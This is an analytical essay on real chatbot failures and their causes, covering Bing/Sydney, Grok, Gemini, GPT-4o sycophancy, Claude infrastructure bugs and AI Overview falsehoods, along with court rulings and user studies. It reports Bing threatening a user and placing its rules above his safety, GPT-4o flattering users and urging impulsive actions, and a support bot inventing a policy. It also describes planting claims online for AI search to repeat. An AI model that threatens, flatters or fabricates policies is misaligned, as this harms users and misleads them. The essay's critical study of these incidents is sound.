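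A model whose training data ended in 2021 could not have gotten the current date from training, so the correct date must have been in the text it received. The release date could have come from an old web page or from training. Either way, the model had both dates and failed to draw the right conclusion from them. After its first denial, every reply continued a transcript in which Bing had already said that the year was 2022.

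The buttons came from the wrapper. Microsoft's instructions required suggestions for the user's next message, and the interface made them clickable. In an ordinary chat about films, these suggestions would have been a small convenience, but here they let the user send an already written confession with a click.

### Threats, declarations and the five-turn limit

Marvin von Hagen, a student in Munich who had published a copy of Bing's instructions, asked it for its honest opinion of him. He also asked whether protecting its rules mattered more than not harming him. Bing searched for his name, found his posts about the instructions and called him a potential threat. "My rules are more important than not harming you," it wrote, adding that it would not harm him unless he harmed it first.

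*'You are irrelevant and doomed'* (Mollman, 2023) recounts a conversation in which the chatbot told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that its name was Sydney and that it loved him, and claimed that he was not happily married. *Bing Unbound* quotes its claim to a reporter from The Verge that it had controlled its developers' webcams. Microsoft's description of the system mentions no access to a camera, and the chatbot's instructions limited its actions to the chat box.

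Another user asked whether Bing could remember their previous conversation. Bing replied that it stored all its conversations, produced an empty box when asked to recall one, and then wrote that it felt "sad and scared". The reply about storage was false, and the statements of feeling fit Shanahan and colleagues' account of a model playing a character.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week* acknowledged that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or be provoked into replies outside its intended tone. Microsoft suggested this happened because very long sessions could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and because the model sometimes reflected the tone of the user's messages.

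Microsoft then limited conversations to five turns each, a turn being one question and one reply, and users to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic and the software cleared the earlier text. *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*, Microsoft's announcement of the change, reported that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. Microsoft did not publish a count of hostile conversations. Willison noted that Bing also began to answer questions about itself with a stock refusal.

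The limit would have ended the *Avatar* conversation before the worst of the hostility, but after the mistake, which came in reply to the user's second message. It also would not have prevented the reply to von Hagen, which opened with "Hello, this is Bing", a greeting that Bing was instructed to use only at the beginning of a conversation. Long sessions may therefore explain much of what users saw in February 2023, but they cannot explain all of it.

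### Rival explanations of Bing's behaviour

Microsoft's account is a version of the idea that the model was continuing a transcript. If the text so far is a quarrel, more quarrelling is a likely continuation. Bing's repetition in the conversation about memory supports this idea. It wrote nine sentences in a row beginning "I feel sad because I have", and each one made another of the same kind more probable. But the idea is a better explanation of how hostility grows than of how it starts. ChatGPT also continues transcripts, but Willison pointed out that it had produced nothing like the same range of strange replies in more than two months of public use.

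Willison half-seriously blamed the instruction to be entertaining. Von Hagen's conversation is better evidence that the instructions mattered. Bing's reply called its rules "confidential and permanent" and described three ways of handling a harmful request. The phrase and the three ways both come almost word for word from the instructions. But the instructions did not rank the rules above a user's safety. Von Hagen's question offered that ranking as an option, and the model chose it.

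Willison later suggested nearly the opposite, that the trouble began when a conversation grew so long that the instructions no longer fit in the model's input. That could apply to a two-hour session, but not to the reply to von Hagen. Microsoft published no test that changed only the instructions.

Search results about Bing may also have influenced its behaviour. It clearly used them in its conversation with von Hagen, and when another user gave it a link to Willison's article, it replied that the article was fictional. As more people wrote about Sydney, searches became more likely to return descriptions of a hostile chatbot, which the model could then continue.

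An earlier report makes it unlikely that the behaviour began this way. On 23 November 2022, before ChatGPT's release, a user in India posted replies from a Microsoft chatbot called Sydney on the company's support forum. One read, "You are irrelevant and doomed." Mollman could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft did not comment. If they were genuine, the chatbot could be hostile before there were news stories about it to retrieve.

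Several commentators thought the model had too little of the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Willison guessed that Microsoft had relied on written instructions instead of training on human preferences. In a post republished by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus discussed the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's suggestions that Microsoft might have found a filter too annoying for a search engine, switched it off to learn what could go wrong, or expected the instructions to be enough. Marcus added that Microsoft might have reused preference training from an older model and found that it didn't work on the new one.

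The contrast with ChatGPT makes insufficient training a plausible cause, but the two products also differed in their models, their instructions and whether they could search. Only the companies could have separated these effects, by running ChatGPT's model inside Bing's wrapper. Microsoft also described Sydney as a codename for a chat feature based on earlier models, so one of those models may have written the November replies in the Indian report. If so, an undertrained GPT-4 cannot have caused them.

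The evidence best fits a combination of these explanations. The model was evidently capable of hostile replies from the first turn, which suggests that its training contributed. The wrapper then gave the model long quarrels to continue, posts about itself to respond to, and buttons that repeated its accusations.

### Grok and South Africa

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company xAI, answers users' posts on the social network X. On 14 May 2025 it began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, and continued for a few hours. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics.

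xAI published an explanation, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* quotes. At about 3:15 that morning, Pacific time, someone had made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The person had got around the company's usual review of such changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts, prevent employees from editing them without review and have staff monitor the bot's answers around the clock.

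This is a clear wrapper fault, although xAI did not disclose who made the change, why, or what the added text said. Grok's replies to users attributed the change to a "rogue employee". This adds no evidence, because the model had no record of who edited its prompt and could have generated the claim from what people were already posting.

xAI's explanation may not cover everything Grok wrote that month. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that Grok also engaged in Holocaust denial in May, and that xAI attributed this to the unauthorised change as well. An instruction about a single political topic does not obviously lead to that.

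### Grok and "MechaHitler"

On 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praise for Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these replies were unprovoked. xAI paused the bot that evening and published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length.

According to the statement, xAI had updated some code at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, discarded instructions to the text that Grok received, and it stayed live for 16 hours. xAI's engineers then ran ablations, which means removing parts of a system and checking whether its behaviour changes. They blamed three of the old instructions:

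- to speak bluntly without fear of offending "people who are politically correct";
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply;
- to reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI found that the second of these caused Grok to give priority to earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over responding responsibly. If users had already filled a thread with abuse, the instruction to reflect its tone called for more. The company removed the old code, reorganised the system and published the new system prompt.

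Grok's posts praising Hitler have the best causal evidence of any case in which a chatbot wrote something alarming, because xAI says it tested individual lines of the prompt. It did not release the results. The tests explain only why the posts began that night. Another model might have followed the same three instructions without praising Hitler, so Grok's training probably mattered too, even though the change was in the wrapper.

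Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had also just added instructions to the public prompt, telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" views if they were substantiated. In its statement, xAI blamed the old instructions, not these new ones. Outsiders could read the public prompt because xAI had published it, as it had promised in May, but the lines the company blamed had apparently reached Grok by another route.

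Within a week, the posts had affected a different model, Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it had none, so it searched the web, found the viral "MechaHitler" meme and gave that as its answer. xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), also covers questions such as "What do you think?", for which the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, but that as an xAI product it should find out what the company or Musk had said. xAI changed the prompts to correct both problems.

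The search returned the meme, and the model treated the joke as a fact about itself. The episode also supports one explanation of Bing's behaviour, that a chatbot with web search may find reports of its own past outbursts and repeat them.

### Gemini's message to a student

In November 2024, a 29-year-old student in Michigan was using Google's Gemini chatbot for homework about the difficulties of ageing. It sent him a message addressed to "you, human" that called him "a burden on society" and ended by asking him to die. CBS News' *Google AI chatbot responds with a threatening message* reports that he was badly shaken, and that his sister, who was with him, worried about how such a message might affect someone who was alone and already considering self-harm.

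Google told CBS News that the message was an example of the "non-sensical responses" that large language models can sometimes give. It said the message had broken its policies and that it had taken action to prevent similar ones. "Non-sensical" is an odd description of a fluent, coherent message aimed at the reader. In its statement, Google did not say what had caused the message or what it had changed.

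Some people online suspected that the student had manipulated the chatbot. He denied doing anything to provoke the message, and Google did not answer CBS News' questions about whether manipulation could have caused it. The message could also have come from something the model learned in training, been triggered by the subject of the homework, or resulted from a chance selection of unlikely tokens. A single screenshot is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

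Google could have learned more by running the same transcript through the same model several thousand times. If similar messages had recurred, it would have meant that something in the transcript or the parameters made them likely. If none had, an unlikely random sample or a temporary fault would have been a more plausible cause. Repeating the test without the system prompt would have shown whether the prompt contributed.

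Part of the failure was in the wrapper. Google says Gemini has safety filters to prevent disrespectful or violent conversations and the encouragement of harmful acts. The filters failed to block this message, whatever caused the model to write it.

### ChatGPT's flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, made it flatter its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

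OpenAI attributed the change mainly to training. Its reinforcement learning combines several weighted reward signals, and for this update the company had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and training scores each possible reply as

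score = (1 − w) × main signal + w × user ratings

A candid reply gets 0.9 from the main signal and 0.4 from users, while a flattering one gets 0.6 and 0.9. If user ratings have a weight w of 0.2 and the main signal has the rest, the candid reply scores higher overall, 0.80 to 0.66. If w is 0.5, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.75 to 0.65, and training makes replies like it more likely. Raising w above 0.375 is enough to reverse the order.

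OpenAI's tests did not catch the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, perhaps because it complimented them. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the model anyway.

The system prompt played some part too. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, who said the company had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. The old prompt included an instruction to adapt to the user over the course of the conversation. OpenAI's longer account does not list the prompt among the causes, and Interconnects (2025) stresses that the company had released new parameters as well as a new prompt.

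The repairs suggest that the model mattered more than the system prompt. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April and changed the system prompt late on Sunday, which it says quickly removed much of the harm. The new prompt evidently did not suppress enough of the flattery for OpenAI, which began restoring the previous model on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and wrote that each change "may have played a part".

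This case resembles two of the others. Microsoft believed that Bing was reflecting its users' tone, xAI blamed an instruction to do that, and ChatGPT's prompt asked for something similar. Only xAI reports having tested the wording by itself, so the resemblance is suggestive at best. But chatbots are often designed to match the user's tone, and this can do harm in a hostile or distressed conversation.

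### Faults in the software that runs the model

Some faults make a product worse without producing anything alarming enough for the news. In August and September 2025, some of Claude's users complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traced the complaints to three overlapping bugs. InfoQ (2025) reports that Anthropic said infrastructure alone was responsible.

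The first bug, which began on 5 August, routed some requests for the Claude Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version able to read much longer texts. At first this affected 0.8% of them. On 29 August, Anthropic changed how it spread requests among its servers, which made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%.

The second bug was a wrong setting on some servers, which caused errors as the software generated tokens. It affected two Opus models for about four days and Sonnet 4 for about nine. The third bug was in a compiler, which translates a program into instructions for a particular chip. The compiler mishandled the step that picks out the most probable tokens before the software draws one, and this affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. When this step fails, the software can choose a poor token even though the model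 gave a better one a higher probability.

Fault reports rarely give rates like these. The figures count requests sent to the wrong server, some of which may still have received good replies. They also don't give the share of users affected. If routing had been independent for each request, someone who sent 50 requests at the initial rate would have had a 33% chance of at least one being misrouted (1 − 0.992⁵⁰). In fact, some users had repeated trouble while others noticed nothing, which made the complaints hard to interpret.

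A second set of faults, in early 2026, affected Claude Code. Anthropic had made three separate changes to the software around the model:

| Change | What went wrong | Fixed or reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning before answers by default | Users found Claude Code less intelligent | 7 April |
| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions, from 26 March | The software kept deleting it, on every turn | 10 April |
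| An instruction to be less wordy, from 16 April | Programming quality fell | 20 April |

The second change was meant to save time when users resumed a session after more than an hour. The software should have deleted the older reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, so the model kept losing the reasons for its earlier decisions. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, users noticed forgetfulness, repetition and strange choices of tools, which could easily look like a decline in the model. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, concluded that the models did not cause the problems.

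The instruction about wordiness was reasonable, but combined with other changes to the prompt, it unexpectedly reduced quality by about 3%, according to InfoQ (2026). Anthropic's tests were too narrow to detect a drop of that size. Staff also missed the faults when they used the program themselves, partly because their versions differed from the public's. Anthropic noted that each change affected different users at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad but inconsistent decline.

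None of these three faults involved speaker labels, so they don't explain why Claude Code published Gareth Dwyer's draft on an instruction he had never given.

Stella Laurenzo, a Claude Code user, collected evidence that outsiders usually lack. She analysed 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool uses, and found that the assistant had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files straight away. InfoQ notes that Anthropic's report does not confirm all her claims, though the symptoms match closely. She could use the files to describe and date the change in behaviour, but only Anthropic could connect it to a particular edit in the software.

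## Case reports of confident false answers

A wrong refund rule looks just like a right one, so people usually discover the mistake only when somebody acts on it, whereas readers can tell at once that a threatening message is a fault. The mistake can happen because the system retrieved a joke or a lie, the model misread an accurate page, or the developer supplied no page on the subject.

### Jokes that passed through retrieval

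In May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews across the United States, one Overview suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to stop the cheese sliding off, and another recommended eating a small rock every day.

The advice about rocks began as an article in The Onion, a satirical newspaper, and a geological software company republished it on its website. According to Google, practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and few web pages discuss the question seriously. Google calls such a gap a data void. The search step found one of the few pages on the subject, and the model summarised and linked to it.

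The answer was therefore grounded but false. The republication probably made the error more likely, because a software company's website has fewer signs that an article is a joke than The Onion's does. The model was also partly at fault, since its training data must have contained plenty of evidence that rocks are not food. But Google's rule that Overviews must rest on top web results may make the model less likely to contradict a bad page.

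The glue answer came from a joke on a discussion forum. Google said in its defence that the odd answers mostly followed searches that people rarely make. Platformer's *Google's AI search setback* objected that how to get cheese to stick to pizza is an ordinary question, which the older version of the search engine had handled well. A data void can explain the answer about rocks but not the one about glue, because there was plenty of sensible advice about pizza and the system used a bad page instead.

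Google made more than a dozen technical changes and described some of them. It improved its detection of nonsensical questions, drew less on satire, and limited the use of forum posts in answers that could mislead people. It also added restrictions on health questions and stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of question where they hadn't helped. The changes it described all affect which questions get an Overview or which pages the Overview uses, so Google evidently thought much of the fault lay in the wrapper.

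Google also reported that fewer than one in 7 million unique queries with an Overview led to a violation of its content policies. Those policies cover harmful or obscene material, and a harmless falsehood might not break them, so the figure does not measure how often Overviews were wrong.

Google said many of the circulating screenshots were fake, including some about smoking during pregnancy and leaving dogs in cars. It advised people to check by running the search themselves. But a different result would not prove a screenshot fake, because Google was removing bad Overviews at the time.

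### Planted claims

People can also deliberately post false claims online for search engines to find. *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women* (Dupré, 2026) describes a US fraud case in which the FBI alleges that two men took about $1.3 million from at least 26 women. One of the men allegedly posed on social media as a professional American football player. Some of the women became suspicious and looked him up. According to the court document, his posts had led search engines and AI to state "occasionally" that he was a player. He also appears to have posted a screenshot of an AI Overview as confirmation. A court has yet to rule on the allegations.

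If the account is right, the women thought they were consulting a second source but were rereading the man's own claims. The retrieved text supported the false answer, as in the experiments with one misleading passage. Comparing the answer with the team's list of players would have shown that it was false. The document also mentions search engines in general, so the problem was not confined to machine-written answers.

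### Air Canada's refund rule

On 11 November 2022, the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the lower rate within 90 days of the ticket's date. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to pay. One of its representatives later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

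Christopher Rivers of the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia, decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) as a case of negligent misrepresentation. He found that Moffatt had proved everything such a claim requires: the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its statement was untrue or misleading, it made the statement negligently, and Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result.

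Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which is his wording, not the airline's. He answered that a chatbot is just part of a company's website, and the company is responsible for everything on the site, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot.

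The airline also pointed out that the correct rule was elsewhere on its site. Rivers replied that it had given no reason why customers should trust one part of the site more than another, or check one against the other. He rejected a defence based on the airline's contract terms because it had not supplied them. He awarded Moffatt 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. (The two fares add up to $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36, so Moffatt seems to have lost $10 to a slip in arithmetic.)

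Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot gave the wrong answer in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which people often cite as an example of AI error. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, so the program may have displayed a reply that an employee had written. The tribunal did not need to know, because the airline was responsible and had to pay either way. Its decision therefore provides almost no information about the technical cause. In a message to a mailing list for lawyers, titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis, though he expected many similar cases.

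### New York's business adviser and Cursor's support bot

New York City opened a chatbot for business owners in October 2023. It ran on Microsoft's AI services and was meant to answer from the city's web pages. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that the chatbot was telling landlords they could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, and shops they could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

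When ten of The Markup's staff asked New York City's chatbot the same question about vouchers, all ten got the wrong answer. This consistency suggests a stable cause, such as a misleading passage that the search kept finding or a mistaken association in the model. The retrieved passages would have helped show which, but the city did not publish them. It kept the chatbot online with stronger warnings. In January 2026 a new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it practically unusable and said he planned to shut it down to save money.

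In April 2025, some users of Cursor, a program for writing code with AI, found that logging in on one computer logged them out on another. One wrote to customer support and got a reply signed "Sam", which said that a subscription covered only one device as a security measure. Other users read about this and began cancelling their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of the company's founders, then wrote that no such policy existed and that the reply had come from an AI support bot. A recent change to the software had probably caused the logouts.

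The policy did not exist, so the bot could not have found it in a document. The bot apparently had no information about the fault and made up a plausible reason for it, when it should have declined to answer or passed the message to a person. The wrapper made this worse by presenting the reply as if a member of staff had written it. Cursor said it would label such replies as AI-generated in future.

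### How two identities become one

An answer can be false even when every page it draws on is true. *Accurate Facts Can Still Produce A False AI Answer* (Forrester, 2026) uses the term "entity conflation" for one form of this error, treating two people or organisations as one.

Martin Bernklau, a German journalist, had reported on court cases for years. According to Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), when he typed his name and location into Microsoft's Copilot, it described him as a convicted child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widowers. His name had appeared beside many crimes because he wrote the articles about them. The false answer could have come from associations learned in training or from errors in processing articles that Copilot had just retrieved.

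The Canadian musician Ashley MacIsaac alleges that an AI Overview confused him with someone with the same surname and falsely reported that he had criminal convictions. According to techhelp.ca's *A court just ruled Google liable for false AI claims*, he says he found out after a First Nation cancelled one of his concerts. No court has tested his claim.

Retrieval can confuse two companies with similar names before the model writes anything. Suppose someone searches for a publisher, A, and the word "scam". No page accuses A of anything, but some pages warn about B, a company with a similar name. In a simplified example, a vector of two numbers represents each text. The first number measures how closely the text matches A's name and business, and the second measures how much it concerns scams. The search is (2, 2), a page about A's magazines is (2, 0) and a warning about B is (1.5, 2). The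 inner product with the search is 4 for the magazine page and 7 for the warning, so the warning ranks higher although it never mentions A.

The model then receives a question about A and a page about B. If it writes that A is "also known as" B, each true statement about B becomes a false one about A, and this single mistake can fill a whole Overview with accusations. Checking the sentences one at a time may not reveal the mistake, because the page does describe, say, unexpected invoices, so the check must also confirm whose invoices they were.

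### The Munich ruling

Something very similar happened to a Munich publishing house and its subsidiary. On 20 January 2026, Google's autocomplete suggested a search for the name of the publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam". The resulting Overview began with "Yes" and said that the business was known for dubious practices, lured customers into subscriptions and often changed its name. It also advised readers not to pay unjustified demands. Six days later, another Overview described the shop as "also known as" a different company and said it billed people after phone calls they could not remember.

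The publishers complained to Google on 2 February. Google could not process the complaint at the address they had used, so the publishers resubmitted it through an online form. A search on 10 February still produced much the same accusations. Later Overviews included a warning not to confuse the shop with the other company.

In a judgment dated 28 May 2026, Munich's regional court banned Google from repeating eight statements about the publisher and seven about its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). (Some news reports, including *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (Connor, 2026), date the ruling to 12 June.) The judges held Google directly liable as the source of the statements. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, remarks that this theory of liability was unusual, though the falsehood was ordinary enough.

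German law generally treats a search engine as only indirectly involved in what other websites publish. The judges gave several reasons for treating an Overview differently. It answered the question in its own words, under headings that none of the linked pages used, and added advice. Google had chosen to offer the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms. Above all, the Overviews contained claims that did not appear in any of the linked pages. The source listed first was a law firm's warning about another company that never mentioned the publishers. The publishers could not have sued the linked websites, which had not made the accusation.

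This comparison with the linked pages, the judgment's best evidence about the cause, shows that the false connection arose inside the product. How it arose is unclear because the judgment contains no record of the passages the model received. The model might have confused the names, drawn on training data or used a page that the Overview did not display.

The court also banned some statements without establishing that they were false. It accepted a sworn declaration that the publishers had no connection with the other companies. But some other claims, such as that the publishers failed to unlock digital content customers had paid for, were so damaging that the court required Google to provide evidence that they were true. Google pointed to customer reviews and forum posts with similar complaints, but the judges did not consider these reliable enough, so they treated the claims as untrue for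 the interim order.

On another point, the publishers had the burden of proof and offered no evidence, so they could not stop Google from linking them to a debt collector. The judges also refused to ban a statement that the business sold subscriptions in a dubious way and collected debts, because they said neither Overview contained it. This is puzzling, since the first Overview, as reproduced in the judgment, ends with almost exactly those words.

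Google said it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

### Links, warnings and the comparison with ordinary search

Google argued that its AI Overviews, like ordinary search results, just present other people's information automatically. This is a serious argument, because Germany's highest civil court ruled in 2018 that search engines need not examine every page before listing it, since such a duty could make them unworkable. They have to act only when someone alerts them to an obvious violation.

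The Munich judges replied that people can use the internet without Overviews, and that Google can compare a summary with its source pages without contacting anyone. Google had asserted, but not shown, that liability would make AI search impossible. The judges did not decide whether Google should be liable before anyone complains, because the publishers had complained.

The comparison they proposed would probably have caught the false connection between the companies. It would not have caught the advice about rocks or the supposed football player, because a source supported each answer. Google's analogy with ordinary search is stronger in those two cases, since the falsehoods began on other people's pages. But a list of links shows each claim under its source's name, while an Overview can present a forum joke as plain advice.

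Google also relies on the links it displays. In a statement quoted by The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), it said that Overviews are designed to "reflect" information already on the web and that people can "dig deeper and verify". In the Munich case, anyone who opened the link to the law firm's page could see that it concerned a different company. Air Canada's link also led to the correct rule. But the Munich judges held that being able to check a statement does not excuse the party that made it. They compared Overviews to newspaper front pages, whose publishers are liable for a self-contained headline even if the article inside corrects it. They added that Overviews would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

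Whether a clear warning would have protected Google remains untested, since the judges wrote that the Overview contained no sign that it might be unreliable. They rejected only Google's more general argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, incorrectly reports that the court found a disclaimer insufficient. Warnings also have a practical limit. New York's chatbot displayed the same warning above correct and false answers, so a landlord could not use it to tell which to doubt.

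### The Berlin ruling

Four days after the Munich judgment, a regional court in Berlin took almost the opposite view of the same feature. In LG Berlin II (2026), a perfume company objected that Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode named its brands when users asked for cheaper imitations, and the court dismissed the case.

| | Munich, 28 May 2026 | Berlin, 1 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint | False accusations against publishers | Brand names in lists of imitation perfumes |
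| Area of law | A company's right to its reputation | Trade marks and unfair competition |
| Content of the source pages | No link between the companies | Comparisons with the branded perfumes |
| How users see the text | As a complete answer | As a summary of other people's pages |
| Who determines its content | Google | The websites and the user's question |

The trade-mark claim required Google to have used the brands in its own commercial communication, with some control over that use. The Berlin judges thought a reasonably attentive user would recognise an Overview as just a new format for search results, and would not connect Google with the perfumes. The perfume seller had not shown that Google favoured its own advertisers. The unfair-competition claim failed because a search engine and a perfume seller do not compete.

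The rulings conflict on what users understand, but their outcomes are compatible, although The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents them as a contradiction. Nobody in Berlin claimed that the lists of perfumes were false, and the company expressly said that its case was not about a failure to act on a complaint. The judges therefore had no reason to consider the legal consequences of an Overview containing an accusation that appears in none of its sources.

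Neither court empirically tested its assumptions about users or about Google's control over the system. The Berlin judges wrote that the result depends exclusively on which published information fits the question. That is hard to reconcile with Google's own account, in which the company customises the model, has it write additional searches and suppresses Overviews on some subjects. The Munich judges came closer to Google's account when they stressed its influence over its algorithms, but that influence does not mean that anyone at Google could have predicted what the system would write about one publisher.

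## Studies of how people use the answers

The Munich and Berlin courts had no evidence about how people read an AI Overview. Researchers have studied this by recording what people click and by showing different groups the same answer in different forms. When the text is the same, any difference in what the groups believe comes from the interface rather than the model.

### What Overviews do to clicks

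In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) ran a randomized experiment on people's own computers. They recruited 1,065 people in the United States who used Google in Chrome and had them install an extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. For 374 of them, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the ordinary results up to fill the gap. Another 396 saw Google's usual pages. More than 95% of both groups noticed no change or were unsure whether there had been one.

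About 42% of searches triggered an Overview. The table compares the two groups on those searches and on the rest.

| | Usual pages | Overviews removed |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an Overview** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| **Other searches** | | |
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches without such a click | 50% | 47% |

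Overviews cut clicks by 38% and raised the share of searches without a click by 33%, or 18 percentage points. The groups did not differ significantly on searches that triggered no Overview, which is good evidence that the Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later gave slightly larger figures, 39.8% and 34.5%, which PPC Land dates to a June 2026 revision. The effect came almost entirely from Overviews at the top of the page, but Google chooses where to put them, so those searches may also differ in other ways.

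Removing the Overviews did not make people less satisfied. Both groups rated their satisfaction, the quality of the information and the ease of finding it at about 4 out of 5. A third group, whom the extension sent to AI Mode for every search, gave ratings of around 3, so the questions were evidently sensitive enough to reveal a worse experience. Many people in the third group dropped out or found a way around the extension, so the true ratings may be even lower.

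The experiment measured clicks and opinions, but not whether people ended up with the right answer. People click on ordinary results both to find answers and to check them. When someone doesn't click, the data doesn't show whether they read a shop's correct opening hours in an Overview or believed a false accusation against a publisher.

People rarely open the sources that an Overview cites. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) followed a panel of users and found that they clicked a cited source on 1% of their visits to results pages with an Overview. They clicked an ordinary result on 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to results pages without an Overview. The study can't establish that Overviews caused this difference, because they weren't assigned at random.

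### Attitudes after reading a summary

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, tested whether a summary changes opinions. (This is not the Xu who audited Google's Overviews.) They showed 2,004 US adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Each page had four results about benefits, four about harms and four neutral ones. Most participants also saw a summary of about 100 words, which GPT-4o had written from those results with instructions to emphasise only the benefits or only the harms.

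The table shows how far the summaries moved people's answers on six-point scales, compared with a page that had no summary. Positive numbers are shifts in favour of the product or practice.

| | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | +0.38 | −0.40 |
| Intention to use it | +0.15 (not significant) | −0.35 |
| Views on policy | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.34 |

These effects are small, about a quarter of a standard deviation for attitudes. Xu, Dash and colleagues conclude that summaries influenced all three outcomes. This is true when both kinds of summary are tested together, but the summaries of benefits significantly changed only attitudes. Moving a summary from the middle of the page to the top strengthened its effect on attitudes, but not on intentions or policy views.

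Everything in the summaries was already in the results, so people were responding to the selection and emphasis. The same model wrote both versions, so the opposite shifts came from its instructions. But the experiment does not show that AI summaries are especially persuasive, because it did not include a one-sided summary labelled as a person's work. The effects also may not last, since participants could not click on anything and half finished the study in under five minutes.

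### Trust and telling right from wrong

*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) distinguishes trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is a choice. A person can use an answer they distrust. Neither measure shows whether people believe the right answers. For example, suppose a product gives 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong, and presents them in four ways.

| Presentation | Right answers believed | Wrong answers believed | Correct judgments |
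|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 64 of 80 | 16 of 20 | 68 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 76 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 77 |
| With a general warning | 48 of 80 | 12 of 20 | 56 |
| With useful links | 68 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 80 |

A correct judgment means believing a right answer or rejecting a wrong one. In the first three rows, people believe the same proportion of right and wrong answers, so they cannot tell the two apart. The explanation raises trust and the warning lowers it, but only the links help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

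The warning stops people from relying on four wrong answers, but also on 16 right ones. This might be worthwhile for doses of medicine, but not for the dates of films. An experiment can measure how well people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it includes both, and many studies of trust do not.

### Citations

In *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), 4,927 US participants rated answers taken from Google's AI Overviews on subjects such as gun control and vaccines. Adding links to sources raised trust by 0.09 points on a seven-point scale, a tiny effect, though statistically significant in such a large sample. Trust did not change significantly when the researchers replaced one of the links in some answers with a broken or irrelevant one.

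Li and Aral conclude that references increase trust even when they are invalid. Their test of this was fairly weak, however, because only one link was invalid and people had to click it to find out. They also did not compare trust in right and wrong answers, so the experiment cannot show whether the links helped people tell right answers from wrong ones.

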